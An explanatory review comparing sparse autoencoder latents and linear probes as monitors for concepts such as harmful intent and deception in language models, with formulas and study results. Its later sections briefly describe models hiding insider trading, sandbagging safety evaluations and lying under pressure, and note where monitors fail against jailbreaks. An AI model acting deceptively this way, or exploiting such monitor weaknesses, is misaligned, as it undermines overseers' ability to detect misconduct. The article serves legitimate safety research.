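# Disagreement between sparse autoencoder latents and linear probes for the same concept

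## How linear probes and sparse autoencoders look for a concept

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two tools for finding a concept inside a language model. A concept is any property an analyst wants to detect, such as harmful intent in a prompt, and in practice a set of labelled examples defines it. A linear probe is a classifier the analyst trains on those examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to split the model's internal state into many rarely active parts. Safety researchers hope to use both to monitor models for deception or misuse. On several such tasks, classifiers built from SAE parts do worse than linear probes, and the two methods can differ in which examples they flag and which directions they find.

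### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. Analysts usually take the activation from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Both methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which all concepts work this way, from a weak version, in which only some do. The success of linear probes across many models supports the weak version, while known cases of nonlinear representation are evidence against the strong one. The distinction matters because a probe only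 needs one concept to be readable along one direction, whereas an SAE needs the whole activation to be close to a sum of such directions.

Researchers use the word feature for a variable that the model itself computes with. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes writing a feature along a direction from reading it back along a direction, using the features "cat" and "happy" as an example. To put numbers on this example, suppose that activations have only two dimensions, that a mention of a cat adds (1, 0), and that a happy tone adds (0.6, 0.8). A happy text about a cat then has the activation (1.6, 0.8). An analyst who reads "cat" by taking the dot product with the cat direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the results) gets 1.6 instead of 1, because the two directions overlap. Using the vector (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly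 1, because its dot product with the cat direction is 1 and with the happy direction is 0. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction along which the model writes it.

If a third feature, for texts that are questions, is added along (0, 1), a happy question about a cat scores only 0.25 on the cat reader, and no other reading vector removes both overlaps. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions despite this interference. This can work if only a few features are active at once, because the errors then stay small. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active together, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read all of them linearly. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

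Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and this was the main argument for training SAEs instead of studying neurons directly. Two 2026 papers have weakened this argument. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But these findings concern neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks. Individual coordinates in the residual stream have no special status, so anyone working there still needs a way to find directions.

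### The linear probe

To build a probe, an analyst collects texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, runs the model on all of them, and stores each text's activation at one layer together with its label. Logistic regression then fits a weight vector w, with one weight per dimension, and a constant b in the formula

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where x is the activation. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b until p(x) is as close as possible to 1 on the positive examples and to 0 on the negative ones. More exactly, it minimises the sum of −log p(x) over the positives and −log(1 − p(x)) over the negatives, usually with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. The language model itself does not change. For any new activation the probe returns a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the concept is present. The vector w is also a result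 in its own right, since it is the direction along which the probe reads the concept. A probe that uses every dimension is called dense.

A model produces activations at every token of a text, so the analyst also has to choose which tokens to use. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token in its main experiments because the model has by then processed the whole text. Other options are to take the maximum over all tokens or to train an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

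A high probe score shows that a classifier can decode the concept from the activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it causally.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, and latent i has the value

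fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

where eᵢ is a weight vector and aᵢ a constant. The latent fires when this value is above zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction dᵢ per latent, each scaled by that latent's value:

x̂ = c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

The full set of directions dᵢ is the dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to the model Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises the average of

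‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x) ‖d₁‖ + f₂(x) ‖d₂‖ + …)

over a large body of ordinary text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes every active latent costly, and λ sets the balance between them. Multiplying by the length of dᵢ closes a loophole: without it, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all the latent values and lengthening the directions to compensate, with no gain in sparsity. Newer designs replace this penalty. TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest values, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

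Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, roughly 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

The encoder formula has nearly the same form as the probe. Both take a dot product with one direction, add a constant and apply a simple function to the result. The probe's direction is learned from labelled examples, while a latent's direction is learned by training the SAE to reconstruct activations with few active latents. Each latent also has a second direction, dᵢ, for writing the feature, whereas the probe's w is only for reading it.

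Training produces numbered latents with no names, so analysts look at the texts on which a latent fires to find out what it responds to. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fires most strongly on passages that mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and they named it after the bridge. Because there are thousands or millions of latents, a language model has to do this work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual procedure. The labelling model receives the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, some on which it fires less strongly and some on which it does not fire, and writes a short description of the pattern. A model then uses the description to estimate how strongly the latent will fire on unlabelled texts. The latent's interpretability score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values.

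A latent's automatic description can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A latent's behaviour on labelled data is therefore better evidence of its meaning than its description is.

### Four ways to compare them

A probe outputs a single score for one concept. An SAE outputs thousands of values, none of which is designated as the score for that concept, so comparing the two requires turning the SAE's output into a classifier for the same labels.

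The strictest way to look for a concept with a sparse autoencoder is to pick the one latent that best separates positive from negative examples and use its value as the score. This single-latent probe tests whether the dictionary has isolated the concept in one unit, as readers of latent descriptions would like to assume. Among a hundred thousand latents, some will fit any small test set by luck, so *Beyond SAEs* (2026) selects the latent using only training examples.

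A k-sparse SAE probe tests whether a small group of k latents, rather than a single one, captures the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues compute each latent's average value on the positive training examples and on the negative ones, keep the k latents with the largest absolute difference between the two averages, and fit a logistic regression to those latents' values. They used k = 16 for probes that a person can still inspect and k = 128 for better performance. If a probe with 20 latents succeeds where the best single latent fails, the relevant information is spread across several latents.

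A linear classifier can also be trained on all latents at once. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues did this in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* to detect harmful prompts about bioweapons, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This tests whether the latents together represent the concept in a form that a linear classifier can use, however many latents it is spread across. However, the classifier has far more weights to fit from the same examples and is harder to inspect.

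The fourth option leaves the latents aside and trains an ordinary linear probe on the reconstruction x̂. Since x̂ has the same dimensions as x, this reconstruction probe differs from the standard probe only in its input, and a drop in its score points to information that the SAE failed to preserve. It is more restrictive than a classifier on all latents. Substituting the decoder formula gives

w · x̂ = w · c + f₁(x) (w · d₁) + f₂(x) (w · d₂) + …

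so a reconstruction probe is a classifier on all latents in which the weight of latent i has to equal w · dᵢ. A classifier on the latents can choose those weights freely. It may therefore succeed where the reconstruction probe fails, for instance if a latent fires on the right examples but its decoder direction overlaps badly with others.

### Scores and test sets

These comparisons usually measure a classifier by its AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless", so it is convenient for comparing methods that score on different scales.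 A working monitor does need a cut-off, and the one chosen in training may not suit new data even if the AUROC is high.

The choice of test data matters at least as much. In-distribution tests use held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests use examples that differ systematically from it, such as the same task in another language, or harmful prompts with a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that the training data did not contain. OOD tests are useful because a classifier can do well in distribution by relying on a spurious correlation. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, one latent reached an AUC of 0.82 at telling AI-written text from human text, though it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, so more test data from the same source would not have exposed the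 problem.

Labels determine every weight of a linear probe, but in an SAE probe they determine only which latents to use and how to combine them, because the dictionary was trained before anyone chose the concept. A win for the linear probe in distribution is therefore unsurprising, as Smith and colleagues remark. They had expected SAEs to have a better chance out of distribution, since a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less able to pick up spurious patterns, but they later became less confident in that argument.

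### One sentence through both methods

One of the simpler tasks Kantamneni and colleagues used was detecting whether a text contains the phrase "living room", as "The cat is asleep in the living room" does. They read the activation of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

The linear probe takes the dot product of that activation with w and adds b. If the result is 3, the formula gives a probability of 0.95, and the probe flags the sentence. The calculation doesn't show which part of the activation mattered, or whether w also responds to sofas and houses.

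The SAE method passes the same activation through an encoder with about 131,000 latents, of which about 114 fire on an average token. Latent 122774 has the automatic description "mentions of living rooms", and a single-latent probe uses its value as the score. A k-sparse probe with k = 8 adds seven more latents. When Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank the eight by relevance, it ranked last a latent for objects and materials in scientific experiments, which had been selected only because its average value differed between the two groups of training texts.

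Latent 122774 reached an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. It therefore tracked something closer to an English phrase than to the concept its description suggested. A linear probe trained on English sentences may also fail in French, since its score there depends on whether the model represents French and English mentions along similar directions. Across the study's eight shifted datasets, however, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

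## Four ways in which a probe and a latent can disagree

An SAE latent can differ from a linear probe for the same concept in four ways. The best known is a lower test score. The two can also flag different examples, point in different directions, or have different effects when an analyst changes them inside the model. A result on one of these is weak evidence about the others, so each needs to be measured separately.

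### A measure for each kind

Accuracy is agreement with the labels, usually measured by AUROC. The performance gap is the difference between the probe's AUROC and the latent's.

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose a probe and a latent each catch 90 of 100 harmful prompts. If the probe misses ten jailbreaks and the latent misses ten prompts in French, they disagree on 20 prompts, and a monitor that flags a prompt when either method does catches all 100. To measure this disagreement, an analyst sets the two cut-offs so that both methods flag the same number of texts, then counts the texts that only one of them flags. The analyst also needs to compare that count with the one expected by chance, because two accurate classifiers agree on most texts even when their errors are unrelated.

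Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.02 for the 2,304 dimensions of Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. Even a modest cosine is therefore much larger than random directions would typically have. However, real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated directions overlap more than random ones.

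For the last measure, the analyst intervenes on the activation x by adding a multiple of the probe's or latent's direction, or by removing the component of x along it, and then runs the rest of the model. Removal replaces x with x − (x · u) u, where u is the direction scaled to length 1. Raising a latent's value by α adds α dᵢ to the activation, where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. The probe and the latent disagree if intervening along one direction changes the model's output, such as how often it refuses a request, and the same intervention along the other does not.

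### Each kind without the others

A probe and a latent can differ only in accuracy because the latent has a firing threshold. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and its scores follow normal curves of equal width for positive and negative texts. A latent has the same encoder direction but fires only above the average score of a positive text. It fires on half of the positives and about 1% of the negatives. All other texts score zero, so the latent cannot rank them, and its AUROC is about 0.75 if ties count as half. The two methods still flag the same texts at any cut-off above the firing threshold, and interventions have the same effect if the decoder direction matches too.

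A probe and a latent can differ only in which texts they flag if they share a direction but use different cut-offs. They rank all texts identically, so their AUROC is the same, but the one with the lower cut-off flags more texts. The analyst should therefore match the number of flagged texts before comparing them. The kinds of disagreement are independent except that a difference in error rate requires a difference in flagged texts, since two classifiers that flag exactly the same texts have the same error rate.

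A probe and a latent can differ only in direction. If two dimensions of the activation always hold the same number, reading along (1, 0) and reading along (0, 1) give the same score for every text, although the cosine between the two directions is 0. If later layers just add the two dimensions together, pushing the activation along either direction also has the same effect.

Now suppose later layers use only the first dimension. The scores still match, but pushing along (1, 0) changes the output and pushing along (0, 1) doesn't. Interventions can disagree even when the reading directions are identical, because raising the latent adds its decoder direction dᵢ, while pushing along the probe's weights adds w.

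### Filters and patterns

Of the four measures, cosine is the easiest to misread, because a probe and a latent can have a low cosine even when they have found the same concept. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why. Neuroscientists often train linear classifiers on signals from many brain sensors and then treat a large weight on a sensor as a sign that the signal of interest is present there. In the simplest counterexample, one sensor records the signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier has weights (1, −1), which cancel the heartbeat, even though the second sensor contains none of the signal.

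Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and how strongly the signal appears in each measurement a pattern. In the example of the cat and the happy tone, the filter is the reading direction and the pattern is the writing direction. A probe's weight vector is a filter, and an SAE's decoder direction is its estimate of a pattern.

Correlated noise can have the same effect as the interfering second feature in that example. Suppose that activations have two dimensions, and that negative texts have a mean activation of (0, 0) and positive texts a mean of (1, 0), so the pattern is (1, 0). The noise around these means is normally distributed, with variance 1 in each dimension and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The second dimension alone carries no information about the concept, but it can be used to estimate the noise in the first.

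If the noise is normal with the same standard deviation in both classes, AUROC equals Φ(s / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here s is the distance between the class means along the reading direction, divided by the standard deviation of the noise along that direction. Reading along the pattern gives s = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76.

The best linear reader is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Here that gives

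w ∝ (1, −0.9)

and with enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction. The distance between the means is still 1 along these weights, because μ has no second component. The variance of the noise falls to 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so its standard deviation is 0.44. This makes s = 2.29 and raises the AUROC to 0.95. The cosine between the probe and the pattern is 1/√1.81, or 0.74, even though both are exactly right about the same concept.

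The probe also depends on the noise in its training data. If the correlation were −0.9, the best weights would be (1, 0.9), which have a cosine of 0.10 with the earlier weights, although the concept and its pattern are unchanged. On this new data the old probe would score 0.65, while reading along the pattern would still give 0.76. Two probes for the same concept can therefore be almost perpendicular, and the best probe for one dataset can do worse on another than reading along the pattern.

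Haufe and colleagues proved that an analyst can recover the pattern from a linear filter by multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data:

a ∝ Σₓ w

Each entry of a is then proportional to the covariance between one dimension of the activation and the probe's score. In the example, multiplying the noise covariance by (1, −0.9) gives (0.19, 0), which points along the true pattern. Using the covariance of all the data, including the difference between the classes, changes only the length of the result. The filter and the pattern point in the same direction if the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but language model activations rarely come close to meeting these conditions.

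The conversion returns the pattern of whatever the probe extracts, which may include more than the intended concept. If the harmful prompts in a safety dataset are longer than the harmless ones, a probe trained on it may rely partly on length, and the recovered pattern will then include length.

### Encoder or decoder

A latent has two directions, so "the cosine between the probe and the latent" is ambiguous. It makes sense to compare the probe's w with the encoder direction eᵢ, since both are filters, and to compare the decoder direction dᵢ with a pattern. The analyst can get the pattern from the formula above or by subtracting the mean activation of the negative texts from that of the positive texts.

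Comparing w directly with dᵢ mixes the two. In the worked example, a perfect decoder direction would have a cosine of 0.74 with a perfect probe. In another two-dimensional case from Haufe and colleagues, the best weights are proportional to (1, 2) and the pattern to (1, 0), which gives a cosine of 0.45.

Even w and eᵢ are not fully comparable, because they are trained against different interference. The probe learns to cancel whatever varies in its labelled examples, while the encoder learns from ordinary text and has to help reconstruct the whole activation. Some SAEs also use the same weights for the encoder and decoder, so each latent has to read along its own pattern. In the worked example, this would limit the latent to 0.76.

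To test whether two methods read the same information, it is better to correlate their scores across many texts than to use cosine, which can overstate or understate their agreement. In the worked example, with equally many positive and negative texts, the correlation between the probe's score and the reading along the pattern is 0.59, lower than the cosine of 0.74. With the two duplicated dimensions, the correlation is 1 and the cosine is 0.

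### Measured alignments

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) gives the most direct figures for language models. Henry studied 17 concepts, including deception, urgency and sentiment, and looked for the closest match to each among the latents of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. The cosine similarities of the best matches ranged from 0.51 to 0.84. The best match among 100,000 random directions in a space of that size would be about 0.09, so the two methods find related structure.

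These figures are weaker evidence about probes than they appear to be. Henry's concept directions are differences between class means, which estimate patterns, and a trained probe's direction could lie much further from the latents. The comparison also covers only one model, Gemma-2-2B, and Henry treats it as a consistency check.

The concept directions in that model are unstable. When Henry split the labelled pairs in half and computed each direction from both halves, the two versions had a cosine of 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. If the errors in the two halves are independent, a direction computed from all the pairs should have a cosine of about 0.93 with the true one, so even a latent that matched the true direction exactly would score below 1. In a companion analysis, the cosine between halves was only 0.62 for the least stable concept, which would put its limit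 at about 0.87. Sampling noise may account for much of the shortfall at the top of the range, but it cannot explain a best match of 0.51.

A probe trained on one half of the pairs still classified the other half well, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.999. Removing the difference-of-means direction from the activations also barely changed a classifier's accuracy, which stayed at about 0.95. Gemma-2-2B apparently spreads each concept over many directions, much like the duplicated dimensions above, so different directions can support equally good classifiers.

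Henry also compared reading a concept by filter and by pattern in six other models. Over 102 combinations of model and concept, logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.998 on held-out texts, while reading along the difference of means gave 0.965. In the 22 combinations where the difference of means scored below 0.95, logistic regression was better by 0.119 on average. For threat severity, causation and authorisation, logistic regression did at least as well as its overall average, so the information was present and the difference of means was a poor way to read it. This fits the two-dimensional example, although each test used only 100 texts and logistic regression reached a perfect score in two thirds of the tests.

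A probe and a latent can also look unrelated simply because they come from different layers. Henry compared a concept's direction at the start and end of the stretch of layers where the concept forms, and found a mean cosine of only 0.285.

A model may also represent one concept along different directions for different kinds of input. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate SAEs on the image and text representations of models that place both in a shared space. An image latent and a text latent both responded to baseball, and their values had a correlation of 0.67 across matching images and captions. The cosine between their decoder directions was 0.58. Even among pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more, the directions usually differed. This comparison uses only decoder directions, so the difference between filters and patterns cannot explain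 the mismatch. Separate training may account for part of it, since two SAEs can learn different dictionaries.

### A readable property without a latent

There may be no single latent to compare with the probe. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a transformer trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event, a burst of light pulses, in a 256-dimensional activation. A small output network called the direction head uses this activation to estimate where the neutrino came from. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the same activations.

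A linear probe distinguished the quarter of events with the largest directional errors from the quarter with the smallest, with an AUROC of 0.925. No single latent passed validation for this property. To pass, a latent normally needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 and had to keep working after the researchers matched events on brightness, number of pulses and other variables. A latent could track the error fairly well and still fail because it was really tracking brightness, so the result does not measure a gap between the probe's AUROC and a latent's.

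The SAE preserved information about the shape of events but spread it across many latents. A linear probe on the raw activation explained 67% of the variance in the vertical spread of the light, and so did a probe on all 1,024 latents. The best single latent explained 10%, and Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues needed 256 latents to reach 90% of the full result. For the duration of an event, the best latent explained 36%, and 32 latents were enough to reach 90% of the full result.

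Another latent did pass validation. It responded to bright events with little noise and separated them from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.911. But it was of little use for ranking all events by likely error, because it fired on only about 14% of them and gave the rest a score of zero.

The effect of an intervention can depend on which output is measured, so any comparison of interventions should specify the output. Setting the same latent to zero changed the direction head's error by 0.03 degrees, about as much as zeroing unrelated latents that fire equally often. The researchers then trained a second output network on the same activations to predict the size of the error, and setting the latent to zero raised the predicted error by roughly a third. A probe direction and a latent could likewise have the same effect on one output of a model and different effects on another.

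## Tests on harmful and deceptive text

Smith and colleagues expected SAE probes to generalise better than linear probes to unfamiliar harmful prompts. A linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can combine many faint patterns, including spurious ones that separate the training examples only because of how they were collected. An SAE probe uses only a few latents. If each latent stands for one clean concept, the few that best predict harm should represent danger or violence, which are relevant in any dataset.

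They divide what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern peculiar to the training examples, and more data from the same source removes it. Spurious correlations hold throughout that source but not elsewhere, while true signal holds everywhere. If two probes are nearly perfect on held-out data from the original source, any difference between them on data from other sources has to come from how far each relies on spurious correlations, not from noise. They hoped sparsity would push a classifier towards the true signal.

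### Bioweapons prompts

Anthropic's 2024 work on detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons was an early test. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat it like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting, so its numbers are weak evidence by themselves. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they trained an SAE with 1 million latents. They also added biology text to the SAEs' training data, which should have helped the SAEs on this task.

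Bricken and colleagues trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts. For each prompt, they used either the activation at the last token or each latent's highest value across all tokens (max-pooling), so that a dangerous phrase in the middle of a long prompt would still count. Max-pooled latents matched or slightly beat raw activations on synthetic test sets, but raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues suspected overfitting, because max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. A classifier with that many inputs is also a poor test of the argument for sparse probes, which depends on using only a few latents.

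The SAE's best result came on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. Translating or encoding the prompts does shift the data, but it changes only their form. The SAE did worse than raw activations on the shift from synthetic to human writing, which is closer to what a deployed monitor encounters.

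The SAE classifier also learned a spurious cue. One latent fired on instructions about academic formatting, and the classifier weighted it strongly toward "harmless" because most of the synthetic prompts with such instructions were harmless. When the researchers added similar instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the linear probe rated almost all of them as harmless, so the probe had learned the same cue. The SAE's advantage was that an analyst could find the problem by looking at the most heavily weighted latents.

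Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual x − x̂, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It did about as well as the classifiers on latents and on raw activations. They suggested, but did not test, that this happens because the sparsity penalty makes latent values too small. If the penalty shrinks a latent's value from 10 to 8, 2 units of the feature remain in the residual, and a classifier there can compensate with a weight five times as large. The residual could then contain a small amount of every feature, including those the SAE had found, so the classifier's success need not mean that the SAE missed the concept.

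### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

A 2025 DeepMind study by Smith and colleagues tested the argument more directly, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Google's open model. It used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing refusals, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

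To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and placed alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text. The OOD set used prompt collections, jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training. A prompt kept its harmful label even if the jailbreak worked, so a probe that detected only the model's refusals would have made mistakes.

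The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the OOD set. Probes on a single latent were much worse and could not fit the training set. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on held-out prompts from the same sources, but its performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the OOD set. The researchers had predicted the opposite. By their own classification, the SAE probe had relied more on spurious correlations than the linear probe had.

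Smith and colleagues tested whether the SAEs did worse than the linear probe because of the text they were trained on. The public SAEs for this model had never been trained on its chat responses. Finetuning them on real chat data closed about half of the gap. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data was no better than finetuning, and adding the probe's own prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference. The SAE training runs varied a good deal, so they could have missed small effects, but a shortage of relevant text does not seem to explain the rest of the gap.

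Linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse. Their AUROC fell by only 0.0018 on held-out prompts from the training sources, but by 0.048 on the OOD set, or 0.039 after finetuning. A drop of 0.048 from an AUROC of 0.999 means that the probe ranks about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, instead of one in 1,000. The SAE may have dropped information that only matters for unfamiliar prompts, or it may reconstruct such prompts less faithfully. Smith and colleagues list four candidate explanations for the wider gap and expect several to apply.

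The comparison understates the practical value of the SAEs, because they had helped to clean the data for both methods. One of the best latents for separating the two original datasets responded to question marks, since Alpaca contained questions while all the harmful examples were instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same cues and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues note that simpler methods might also have found these differences, since Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar problems by reading a linear probe's highest-scoring texts.

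A score of 0.999 also leaves almost no room for improvement, so the study could hardly have shown an advantage for SAE probes. Harder tests of linear probes suggest that the near-perfect score was partly due to the choice of prompts. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 models on harmful and benign requests that were reworded, reframed as persuasion or wrapped in jailbreaks. At the last token of the user's request, linear probes did only about as well as classifiers that used a separate model's summary of the text instead of the tested model's activations. At the last position before the reply, the best monitors detected more harm, but the improvement tracked the model's own decision about whether to refuse.

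*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a similar weakness. Its probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, and a cut-off chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. Neither study reports how an SAE probe would have done on the same prompts. But their results show that it should be possible to beat a linear probe at detecting harm, which the DeepMind test could not show.

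### Deception

Deception is harder to label than harmful intent, because the same sentence can be honest in one situation and a lie in another. In 2025 the safety organisation Apollo Research trained several deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including SAE probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes and reuses Apollo's training design. A system prompt tells the model to be either honest or deceptive, a user asks for a fact, and the model's answer contains the opening words of a true statement. Because the answer is identical in both versions and stops before it becomes true or false, a probe on those words can learn only from what the instruction has changed inside the model.

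Apollo then tested the probes on situations in which a model hides insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the methods performed relatively similarly at separating deceptive from honest responses. The gap between methods thus seems to depend on the negative examples. Unrelated conversations matter a lot for a monitor because they make up most of its input and every false alarm on them takes up someone's time.

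In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared the two methods on Gemma-2-27B. They trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, using either the activations at layer 31 or the values of 131,072 latents at the same layer. They then tested the probes on four kinds of lie that were not in the training data. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression in each case.

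| Kind of lie | Linear probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a wrong answer under pressure from a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The gap almost disappears here because the linear probe fails too. In the last row, both methods score well below 0.5, so they tend to rate the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Moustafa and colleagues also asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, and trained probes on the resulting activations with labels from each test set. On held-out examples from the same set, these probes scored between 0.61 and 0.92, both with raw activations and with latents, so the failure is not simply due to a lack of information in the model.

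With the default cut-off of 0.5, the linear probe caught 32% of the lies about hazardous knowledge and the SAE probe caught 13%, a much larger difference than you would expect from their AUROCs. The linear probe may simply have flagged more texts overall. Moustafa and colleagues did not test for statistical significance, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

A linear deception probe can also depend mainly on information outside the latents that seem to match it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a published probe for Qwen3-8B and removed the latents that best aligned with it. This flipped about a third of the probe's predictions when it was applied to the SAE's reconstruction, but almost none when it was applied to the raw activation. Listing those latents would therefore help explain how the probe works on the reconstruction but miss most of what it uses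 in practice.

Labelled latents used without a trained probe have had mixed success. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), attempts to detect strategic lying with SAEs failed, but latents showed clear differences between responses to insider trading prompts. Those responses differed in whether the model made a trade, found one without making it, or did neither. A latent that separates them could be tracking trading or refusal rather than deception.

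### Content moderation on GPT-4o

Among large laboratories, OpenAI has reported the most favourable results for SAEs. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with 512,000 latents on a version of GPT-4o. They compared ways of detecting harassment, violence, factual errors and positive sentiment. Their main SAE probe, a k-sparse probe on max-pooled latents with k = 1,000, generally beat a linear probe on the last token when there was plenty of training data.

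Much of this advantage came from pooling. The SAE probe was much weaker when it used only the last token, while max-pooling raw activations did not help. This makes sense because a latent's highest value shows how strongly its pattern appeared anywhere in the text, whereas the maximum of a residual-stream coordinate has no such meaning. But in sentiment classification with few training examples, the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than probes on the last token. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the model already gathers most information about sentiment at the last token, so the other tokens mainly add noise. That may also be why Smith and colleagues found little benefit from max-pooling for harmful intent.

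Tillman and Mossing also tested probes on the latents' values before the activation function sets most of them to zero. At the last token, such a probe was competitive with the ordinary linear probe for sentiment. This is unsurprising because a weighted sum of values before thresholding is itself a linear probe. But the result suggests that thresholding, which makes the latents sparse, discarded useful information in this task. With max-pooling, classifiers using values from before and after thresholding did about equally well.

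SAE probes did not always keep their advantage when the data changed. The researchers trained the harassment and violence probes on English text and tested them on other languages. For both categories, they also tested a shift between single messages and longer conversations. In two of these four cases, SAE probes did worse on the new data than last-token linear probes with the same score on the original data. The estimates are rough because the test sets for both categories had only 522 examples before the researchers split them by language or format.

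Prompted probing, a simpler technique, did at least as well overall. The analyst adds a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and trains a linear probe on the model's activation at the end of the question. This needs extra computation for every text but less training data than the alternatives. On shifted data, it matched or beat the ordinary linear probe in all four cases. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing when the extra computation is available, and SAE probes when it is not, provided the developer has the resources to train an SAE.

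### Newer models and dictionaries

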